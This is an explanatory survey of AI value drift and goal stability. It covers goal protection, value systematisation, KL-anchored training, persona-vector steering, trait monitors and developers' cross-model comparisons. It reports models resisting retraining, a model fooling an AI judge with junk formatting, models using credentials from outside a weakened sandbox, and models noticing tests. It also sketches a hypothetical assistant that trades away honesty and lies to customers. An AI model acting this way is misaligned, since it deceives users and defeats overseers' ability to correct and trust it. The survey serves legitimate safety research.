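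Southan and colleagues defend a limited claim. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and they do not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. An AI could also protect its goals for reasons other than means-rationality. In a popular illustration of goal-content integrity, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. He might refuse because he thinks killing is wrong regardless of what he wants, but a paperclip-making AI would have no corresponding belief about paperclips.

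### Why assume a fixed goal

The argument for stability starts with an agent that already judges everything by a goal it can protect. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asks why anyone should expect such an agent. Writers on AI risk often imagine a "wrapper", a permanent top-level goal that determines when the system uses each of its abilities. Nothing the system learns while using those abilities can change the goal.

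Nostalgebraist notes that the wrapper does not explain what makes such a system capable. The goal of making paperclips, for example, does not give a system the skill to win at chess. Humans became far more capable than other apes without a wrapper, and they often allow or even welcome changes in their goals. The stability argument explains why a system with a fixed goal would keep it, but not why evolution or training would produce such a system.

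One reply is that capable agents would make their own goals stable. An example is a woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. She keeps turning on a switch, and the werewolf keeps turning it off, so both waste their effort. As a human, she would like to cure the condition or chain up the werewolf. The two could also agree to become a single creature with a compromise goal. Both selves would prefer stable goals, though they would disagree about which goals to make permanent. The better she was at planning and at altering herself, the sooner the conflict would end.

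This story gives a reason to expect goals to become stable eventually, but only after a large change. A cure would eliminate the werewolf's goals, and a compromise would alter both sets. Something similar could happen to an AI that acted on different values in different situations, then became capable enough to reconcile them. Safety tests run before that change would have examined goals that the finished system no longer had.

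Another reader doubted that there was much pull towards a single fixed goal. Training data has an enormous effect on what every existing AI system learns, so this reader expected it to matter far more than any general tendency. Neither side had an experiment on this point. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* also argues that a general AI's aims would have a substantial chance of changing during its lifetime. If they did, developers would need to design the process that guides those changes so that the AI settles on acceptable aims.

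Another reply is that a capable agent changes its values for good reasons. Suppose a person has learned not to steal and to be nice, and must decide which charity to support. Those rules give little guidance, so the person considers classical utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total happiness they produce. But utilitarianism also applies to familiar cases, and it might recommend stealing in some of them. The person can then modify the theory, use it only for choosing charities, or reject it.

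In this account, the person adds a value because the existing ones are not enough, and the existing values limit what the new one can be. A more capable agent would probably encounter more unfamiliar situations and so add values more often. Its values could change a great deal over time, although the agent would have to find each change acceptable when it was made.

### What self-protection leaves exposed

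Turner's account of value drift does not assume a single fixed goal, but it also explains how capable agents could protect their values. In Turner's view, an agent's dominant values influence which experiences it chooses, so it can avoid rewards that would displace those values. Someone who cares most about her family and work, and who understands what cocaine would do to those priorities, has a good reason never to try it. Better predictions would help her avoid less obvious dangers.

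Herd thought Turner had made a strong case, but not one strong enough to solve the stability problem. He expected this protection to work only for the agent's most central value, if at all. It might not preserve the balance among many values, and it would not stop slow changes that nobody noticed.

#### Trading one value for another

Suppose an assistant values finishing tasks and being honest, with weights of 60 and 40. It can accept a change to itself that would raise the share of tasks it finishes by 10 percentage points and lower the share of its statements that are honest by 12 percentage points. By its present values, it would gain 60 × 0.10 = 6 and lose 40 × 0.12 = 4.8, so it accepts the change even though it will be less honest.

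If the change also reduces the weight on honesty from 40 to 25, the next bargain becomes easier to accept. Suppose the assistant can now gain another 10 points of finished tasks by giving up 20 points of honesty. Under its original weights it would have refused, since it would have lost 8 and gained only 6. After the earlier change, the loss counts as only 5, so it accepts again. Measured by its original values, the two changes together lose 12.8 and gain 12.

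An assistant that had foreseen the second offer would have refused the first. Greater foresight helps here, but the assistant would still have given up honesty if the first offer had been the only one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about self-preservation. Survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but whether the agent will try to survive depends on what else it values and how much. Similarly, an agent with many values may not preserve them all, even though each value would be better served if it were preserved.

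#### Slow changes

An agent that is good at spotting sudden changes can still miss slow drift. Suppose the weight it places on honesty falls by 0.1% every day, and it investigates only daily changes of more than 1%. It would never investigate, even though the weight would fall by about 31% in a year. If it compared the current weight with a record from the first day, using the same threshold, it would notice the change on day 11.

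Such a record works only if the agent keeps interpreting it the same way. An agent might store the instruction "protect the customer's interests" in an unalterable file, yet learn from years of sales data to count every purchase as being in the customer's interests. The file would preserve the goal's wording but not its meaning. Locking the goal's code would have the same weakness, as with the diamond maximiser's counting rule.

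An agent that cared about customers would have a reason to prevent this too, if it foresaw it. But it cannot know in advance what it will discover, and it cannot reject every change to its concepts, since some of them correct mistakes. More intelligence would help it recognise that its concepts might shift, but might also lead to more discoveries that could shift them.

#### Protecting the wrong goal

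Where self-protection works, it preserves bad goals as well as good ones, as with the realistic chess agent. If capability made goals stable, developers would therefore need to get the goals right before the system could defend them, and they would need a way to check that they had.

Even if each AI system kept its goals, goals could still change from one system to the next. Companies keep training new models, and a new model's goals may differ from those of the model it replaces. An AI that wanted its goals to last would need to influence the training of its successors or avoid being replaced.

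### How reflection could replace many values with a few

In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo described a way that greater capability could change an agent's goals. In this process, which he calls value systematisation, an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Scientists do something similar when they explain the fall of an apple and the orbit of the Moon with one law of gravity. In ethics, utilitarians treat ordinary rules against lying and stealing as rough guides to producing happiness.

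Suppose training has taught an assistant to apologise for delays, give prompt refunds and quote accurate delivery dates. The assistant notices that all three usually please customers, and adopts customer satisfaction as the value behind them. Accurate dates please customers in 95 of 100 cases. In the other five, the truth would upset them and a lie would not. The assistant used to tell the truth in all 100 cases, but now it regards the old rule as mistaken in those five and lies.

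Systematisation reduces the number of goals an agent has, whereas secondary reinforcement adds to them. Systematisation could therefore remove an AI's protective variety of values, as Herd thought possible. It also tends to produce broad goals about the state of the world, which are the goals an agent has most reason to defend. An agent might change drastically while reflecting and become very stable afterwards.

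A more capable agent has several reasons to systematise its values. It is better at finding patterns in them, it encounters more situations that its old rules don't cover, and it may lose more when its values conflict. However, it might want more than simplicity. The delivery rule could have been valuable because it was honest, and an agent that valued honesty would count the five lies against the new principle. It could then keep honesty as a separate value, as a person might accept utilitarianism for charitable giving and still refuse to steal.

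More than one simple principle usually fits the old rules, too. Accurate dates and prompt refunds could equally be examples of treating people fairly, a principle that would not permit the lies. A very capable system might also have less need to simplify, because it could easily store and apply thousands of separate rules. It is therefore uncertain how far systematisation would go, or which principle the system would adopt. Developers could test models before and after long reflection, using cases where the old rules and the most likely principles conflict.

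### Byrnes's dilemma

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a future AI that learns continually, as a human brain does. He describes a "value drift dilemma" about whether developers should lock in some of the AI's current values, such as the belief that torture is bad. Locking them in would rule out moral growth, and the result could break when the AI's picture of the world changes. But if the values are left open to change, nobody can work out what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding.

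He describes a related dilemma about feedback, in which a system labels events as good or bad and the AI learns from the labels what to want. If the AI never stops learning from the labels, new technology will eventually create situations where they no longer match what people intended. If it does stop, it will still discover new things about the world, and its earlier lessons will no longer mean what they did.

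Byrnes finds both sides of each dilemma intuitively unacceptable. He writes that he kept rejecting one approach because of one side, then the alternative because of the other, until no solution seemed possible. He now regards the dilemmas as facts of life, because they would apply to humanity's future even if nobody could build such an AI.

If he has to choose, he mostly prefers to keep the feedback going, as human societies do now, rather than lock values in. He also hopes to postpone some of the changes by having the AI help people work out what to do next before it deploys any radical technology. But he notes that careful philosophical thinking alone could severely shift an AI's picture of the world. He quotes the writer Wei Dai's remark that losing faith in God is a fairly mild shift by comparison, since a world of people and ordinary matter remains. A picture of the world that contained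 only microscopic particles would be much further from the one in which people learned their values.

Byrnes trusts the AI to use foresight to preserve the values it considers important. This repeats the argument for goal-content integrity, including its gaps. The AI would need to care about the future, recognise which changes were dangerous and understand its old values after learning new things. His preference for keeping values open is reasonable if those conditions hold, but he offers no evidence that they would.

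An agent may also have more reason to preserve some of its values than others. Byrnes distinguishes desires about outcomes, such as wanting people to be happy, from desires about one's own conduct, such as taking pride in being honest. He thinks a safe human-like AI would need both, but worries that the desires about outcomes might eventually displace those about conduct. The dispute about Marian suggests one reason. An agent that wants a certain future has a reason to keep wanting it, but it may take pride in honesty today without planning to stay honest.

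Greater capability could also change what an AI does without changing its values. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. An AI far more capable than the people around it could think of lies that nobody would detect, so a similar disposition might no longer keep it honest. He also gives the opposing view that people can care about how they would look to Jesus or even to a cartoon character, who will never catch them. An AI with that kind of pride could stay honest even when nobody could catch it.

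### Evidence from larger models

Most of these arguments concern agents that nobody has built. The most relevant measurements come from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes. They tested whether each model's choices were coherent, meaning that a single scale of value could explain them. No such scale can explain preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

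Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models generally made more coherent choices, and that they also expressed more opposition to having their preferences changed in the future. This is roughly what the argument for stability predicts. However, the models were answering questions about hypothetical changes, so their answers do not show that they would act to prevent a real one.

Coherence is also different from stability. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C before fine-tuning, then reverses that order afterwards. Its choices are coherent both times, but its preferences weren't stable. Comparing small and large models, each measured only once, can't reveal such a change. The larger models were also trained differently, so their size may not be what made their choices coherent.

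Because the method forces a model to choose between two outcomes, the model will appear to have a preference even if it would have called them equally good. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that leading models' answers to questions about cultural values varied considerably with the format of the questions. Consistent answers within one format may therefore reflect the format as well as the model. Survey answers also don't show what a model would do in a long task.

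Evidence about behaviour is mixed. Newer models were better at keeping to their assigned goals in simulated trading, but prompts set those goals, so the result is about how well the models follow instructions. Emergent misalignment occurred in a 70-billion-parameter model, so size alone does not prevent training from changing how a model responds.

Some models have also resisted retraining in experiments. To test whether this resistance is related to capability, researchers would need to fine-tune models of several sizes from one family in the same way until all had learned the new task equally well. They could then compare how much each model's choices had changed in long tasks unrelated to the training.

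A further comparison could show whether the models were protecting their goals. Some copies would receive an accurate description of how training would change them, and others a description of the same length about something else. If the larger models changed less only when they had been told about the training, foresight would be a likely cause. If they changed less in both groups, their preferences might simply be harder to shift, perhaps because pre-training had reinforced them with more examples. This stability would not require any wish to stay the same, and developers might be able to overcome it with more training data.

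## Methods for limiting drift and what they cost

Developers can limit drift without relying on an AI to protect its own goals. They can penalise a model during training for moving away from an earlier version, or monitor its internal activity and behaviour for changes and then correct them. Both methods need a standard of comparison, such as an old copy of the model or a test score. If that standard is faulty or changes over time, the method can preserve a mistake or allow drift.

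### Penalising distance from a reference model

In reinforcement learning, developers usually anchor a model's outputs. They keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference, and train the working model to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(q ‖ a).

Here E[r(y)] is the average reward of the model's answers, q(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y, and a(y) is the probability the reference gives to it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

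KL(q ‖ a) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/a(y)),

is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. The weight β sets the price of that distance.

Exactly one set of probabilities gives the best total:

q*(y) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of a(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts, physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

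Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 under the reference. A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0. With β = 1, A's weight is 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27 and B's is 0.9, so A's probability rises to 0.27/1.17 ≈ 0.23. With β = 0.25, A's weight is 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46, and its probability rises to about 0.86.

In the first case, the model stops at 0.23 because going further would lower the total. The total is 0.10 if the model stays at 0.1, 0.16 if it moves to 0.23, and −0.73 if it moves to 0.86.

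The formula also implies that the ideal solution preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two answers with equal rewards. This holds less well in practice because training calculates the penalty only on the prompts it uses, but updating the weights can also change the model's answers to other prompts.

#### How small steps add up

The penalty limits drift only while the reference stays the same. Suppose developers train the model in four rounds with β = 1 and the same rewards. They can keep the original reference throughout or replace it after each round with the newly trained model.

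| | Probability of A, original reference | Probability of A, reference replaced each round |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Round 1** | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| **Round 2** | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| **Round 3** | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| **Round 4** | 0.23 | 0.86 |

Four rounds at β = 1, each with a new reference, reach the same result as one round at β = 0.25. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) gives the general rule that k rounds at β have the same ideal result as one round at β/k. Each round multiplies A's share by another factor of e^(r/β). The divergences of the four smaller steps add up to only 0.38, compared with 1.58 for a single jump that takes A's share from 0.10 to 0.86.

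Developers may still want to replace the reference, because doing so can produce better models. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and compared the results with existing summaries. A model with 1 billion weights won 62.2% of the comparisons after training with a fixed reference and 78.1% when they reset the reference periodically. Lowering β should in theory have the same effect, but it did not match this result. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that long training between resets leads the model to solutions where the reward model is more accurate.

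The reference can also change between stages of training. In the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, preference optimisation used the fine-tuned model as its reference, so the penalty discouraged drift away from the opinions that fine-tuning had just introduced. When they compared algorithms on ordinary preference data, SIMPO, the only one without a reference, increased supportive answers the most on all three topics. This is consistent with references limiting drift, but the algorithms also differ in other ways.

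*Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses a single reference for every update and sets a total drift budget before training begins. The aim is to find the direction of change that most improves the target task within that budget. In the paper's experiments, an instruction-following model fine-tuned on plain question-and-answer pairs drifted steadily and got worse at reasoning, so a larger change does not always bring more skill. A fixed budget is a drawback if the reference is flawed, because correcting a bad habit uses up the budget just as acquiring one does.

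#### What the penalty costs and what it prevents

Ackermann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems. In some runs, a fixed rule checked the answers, and in others, an AI judge that had the correct answer scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems the models solved correctly.

| Training | Rule, 0.5 billion weights | Rule, 1.5 billion weights | Judge, 0.5 billion weights | Judge, 1.5 billion weights |
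|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Divergence penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With a reliable rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight percentage points and the larger one's by almost nothing. With the judge, training without a penalty ruined the larger model. The way this kind of failure happens was visible in the smaller model's runs, where the model learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The results for the larger model come from single runs.

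Some developers have stopped using the penalty when a rule can check the answers. Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing it with gradient regularisation, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights make little difference to the reward. This method did best in all four comparisons, but it doesn't limit how far a model moves from its starting point. It could therefore protect against gaming the reward while leaving the model's values freer to drift than the penalty would, though the experiments did not measure values.

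### Reading and steering traits inside the model

A penalty on outputs treats every departure from the reference alike. Developers worried about one trait, such as dishonesty, can instead look for it in the model's internal activity. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in that activity linked to traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Researchers find such a direction by comparing the model's average activity when it displays the trait and when it does not.

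Suppose two neurons have average activities of (5, 6) when a model flatters the user and (2, 2) when it does not. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length of 5 gives the direction d = (0.6, 0.8). Researchers measure the trait in new activity h by calculating h·d. If the activity on neutral questions moves from (3, 3) to (4, 4.5) during fine-tuning, the measurement rises from 4.2 to 6.0, which suggests the model has become more inclined to flatter.

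Researchers can also use the direction to change the model. Subtracting a multiple of d while the model writes weakens the trait. Preventative steering adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If the training examples contain flattery, the added vector makes the model produce flattering answers without any change to its weights. Training then shifts the weights less toward flattery, so the model should flatter less once the vector is removed.

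In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised that trait's score from 4–34% to 89–100%. The strongest steering they tried lowered the final sycophancy score to 28–76%, depending on the model, but the hallucination score remained at 70% or more in all three.

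Steering also affected behaviour it was not aimed at. In the largest model, steering against hallucination reduced compliance with harmful requests on the HarmBench test from 91.2% to 6.3%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination examples had apparently weakened the models' refusals, and steering may mostly have counteracted that damage.

Steering against sycophancy had mixed effects on harmful compliance. The largest model's compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, but its score on StrongREJECT, where lower is better, fell from 67% to 61%. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of runs, so they did not reveal these shifts. Each result comes from one run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

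A knowledge test can also miss damage to the model's writing. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that strong steering made a model's text incoherent while its knowledge scores barely changed. The text deteriorated faster when the researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed one.

#### A monitor for training checkpoints

Developers can use trait directions to watch for drift without steering the model. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They calculated each direction once, before fine-tuning, using instructions that expressed or contradicted the trait. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far the model's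 average activity had moved along each direction.

A statistical model then converted the seven changes into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The researchers had fitted this model to earlier fine-tuning runs in which they had measured both the changes and the rate. The monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints of four models, fine-tuned on datasets that were new to it. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms for 5 of the 251 others (2.0%). A monitor based on a single persona vector for evil missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms for 25.5% of the others.

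The monitor also distinguished harmful drift from large but harmless drift. The researchers fine-tuned pairs of models on dangerous and safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In one model, the safe answers caused 72% as much movement as the dangerous ones, but the predicted rate of misalignment was 21% as high. The amount of movement alone would not have clearly separated these runs.

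The alarm seldom gave early warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before measurements showed the problem in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Its main advantage is that developers can run the expensive behavioural tests only when it goes off.

The monitor also depended on having examples of the failure it was meant to detect. When Nghiem and colleagues prepared it without three datasets of harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out the extreme-sports data, it missed 68%. A monitor prepared on smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and still missed 16.4% after they refitted it. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and refitting did not make it reliable on them.

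#### When the directions themselves move

A trait direction is a fixed readout, so it can lose accuracy if the model's internal representations change. Evidence on how much they change is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that language models' activity patterns stayed highly aligned even after substantial fine-tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning erased about 80% of the concepts identified in an image model.

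The second study used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. After fine-tuning, the old dictionary described the activity less accurately than the average would have. Penalising changes in the model's representations limited this loss of accuracy, though Si and Qin found that such penalties can slow new learning.

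Both findings could hold for the same model. If the activity of two neurons changes from (10, 1) to (10, 0), the two patterns have a similarity of 0.995 out of 1, but whatever the second neuron represented is gone. A trait that accounts for a small part of the total activity could disappear in the same way.

Researchers can use one dictionary for every checkpoint, as in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which compares each feature's average activity at the start and end of training. An increase suggests that training amplified the feature, and a decrease suggests that training suppressed it. But a feature can also appear suppressed because the model has started to represent the same thing with a different pattern.

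Recalculating a trait direction at every checkpoint would account for changes in how the model represents the trait, but it could hide changes in what the model counts as that trait. Suppose researchers find the honesty direction by telling the model to be honest and then to be dishonest. If training has taught the model that leaving out bad news is honest, the new direction will reflect that idea of honesty, and the model may still score well when it does so. Testing both the old and new directions against human-labelled answers would help reveal this.

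### Correcting drift from outside

Repeated correction can keep a value close to its target even if nobody can prevent the individual changes. Suppose a number x measures how far a model's honesty has moved from where its developers want it, and each update changes x by a random amount of typical size s. Without correction,

x(n+1) = x(n) + s·ε(n),

where ε(n) is random noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The random changes partly cancel, so the typical deviation grows with the square root of the number of updates. After 1,000 updates it is √1000 × s, or about 32s.

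Now suppose developers remove 10% of the deviation at each update:

x(n+1) = 0.9x(n) + s·ε(n).

The variance V, the square of the typical deviation, settles where V = 0.81V + s². This gives V = s²/0.19, so the typical deviation levels off at about 2.3s. A weak correction is enough because it acts at every step. If developers removed 10% of the deviation only once every 100 updates, the typical deviation would still be about 21s just before the tenth correction.

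The calculation assumes that the changes are independent and have no preferred direction. Correction also helps when drift is steady in one direction. If each update also adds 0.1s in the same direction, the average deviation reaches 100s after 1,000 updates without correction but levels off at 1s with it. A sudden large change is harder to handle, since the agent might do serious harm before repeated 10% corrections bring it back.

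The calculation also assumes that the agent does not resist correction, as does Herd's preference for AI that follows instructions. The calculation further assumes that developers can change the value when they want to, which is not certain. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, balanced training data made a partisan model neutral under one training method but hardly changed it under another.

#### Correcting towards a faulty measure

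Developers can't observe x directly, so they measure m = x + e, where e is the error of their test, and correct the model until m is close to zero. If the test has a constant error of 5s, the model settles around x = −5s even though m is close to zero. Stronger correction only brings it there faster.

An error that changes over time moves the model with it. If e falls by 0.01s at each update, then after 1,000 updates the readings still vary around zero, but the model's honesty has moved by about 10s. For example, if the developers kept replacing an AI judge with newer versions, each penalizing flattery slightly less, the model could become more flattering while its scores stayed level.

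Human judges can shift too, as they get used to a model's style or change their minds about what they want. Some of these shifts may be improvements, in which case a model that follows them is doing what people intend. To tell a change in the model from a change in the judge, developers could keep a set of old answers and have each new judge score them again. If the scores rise, the judge has changed.

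Correction can also miss behaviour that the test doesn't cover. After Dubiński and colleagues retrained the model on harmless conversation, it passed the usual tests but still gave a few misaligned answers in the format of its earlier coding data.

### What developers compare between models

Anthropic publishes comparisons of how each of its new Claude models behaves relative to earlier ones, and these show both gains and losses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

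An overall score can hide such differences. Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on an automated behavioural audit, where it scored better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a range of measures. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, includes a score for "character drift", where lower is better. Mythos Preview scored about 1.025, and earlier models scored 1.15 to 1.20. Both sets of results compare different models, so they don't show whether any one model's character changed during its training.

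The largest recorded change concerns models escaping a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox in more than 1,800 test scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the share of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox.

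| Model | Scenarios with use of outside files or credentials |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop from 39% to about 3% is far too large to be chance, but the last two models differ by only about four scenarios. The cause of the drop is less clear. Training may have made the newer models keep to such limits in general, or only in situations like these. The models may also have detected the test. Mythos 5.2's outputs mentioned a possible evaluation more often than earlier models' outputs did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

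The tests can also leave out situations that matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. This change in what Anthropic knew does not in itself show that the models' motives had drifted.

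As part of its case for safety, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It also lists reasons this argument might fail, including that a model's tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger. Experience with earlier models is good evidence as long as new ones resemble them, so the argument is weakest for a model that has changed abruptly.

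The timing of a test also matters. *Section 4a* of the summary on Mythos Preview reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment tests before staff could use the model as an agent. The tests missed its most concerning behaviours, which appeared only in later monitored use. Outside testers may also examine a different checkpoint from the public release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that the evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of the model that was better at AI research than the released one. METR's findings apply to the released model only to the extent that later training did not change the relevant behaviour.

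If developers compare each model only with its immediate predecessor, small losses could add up unnoticed, as they can with a moving reference. Opus 5.5, for example, scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on election integrity, within the margin of error. Developers could catch a run of such losses by also testing each new model against the oldest one they still have, using the same questions and judge.
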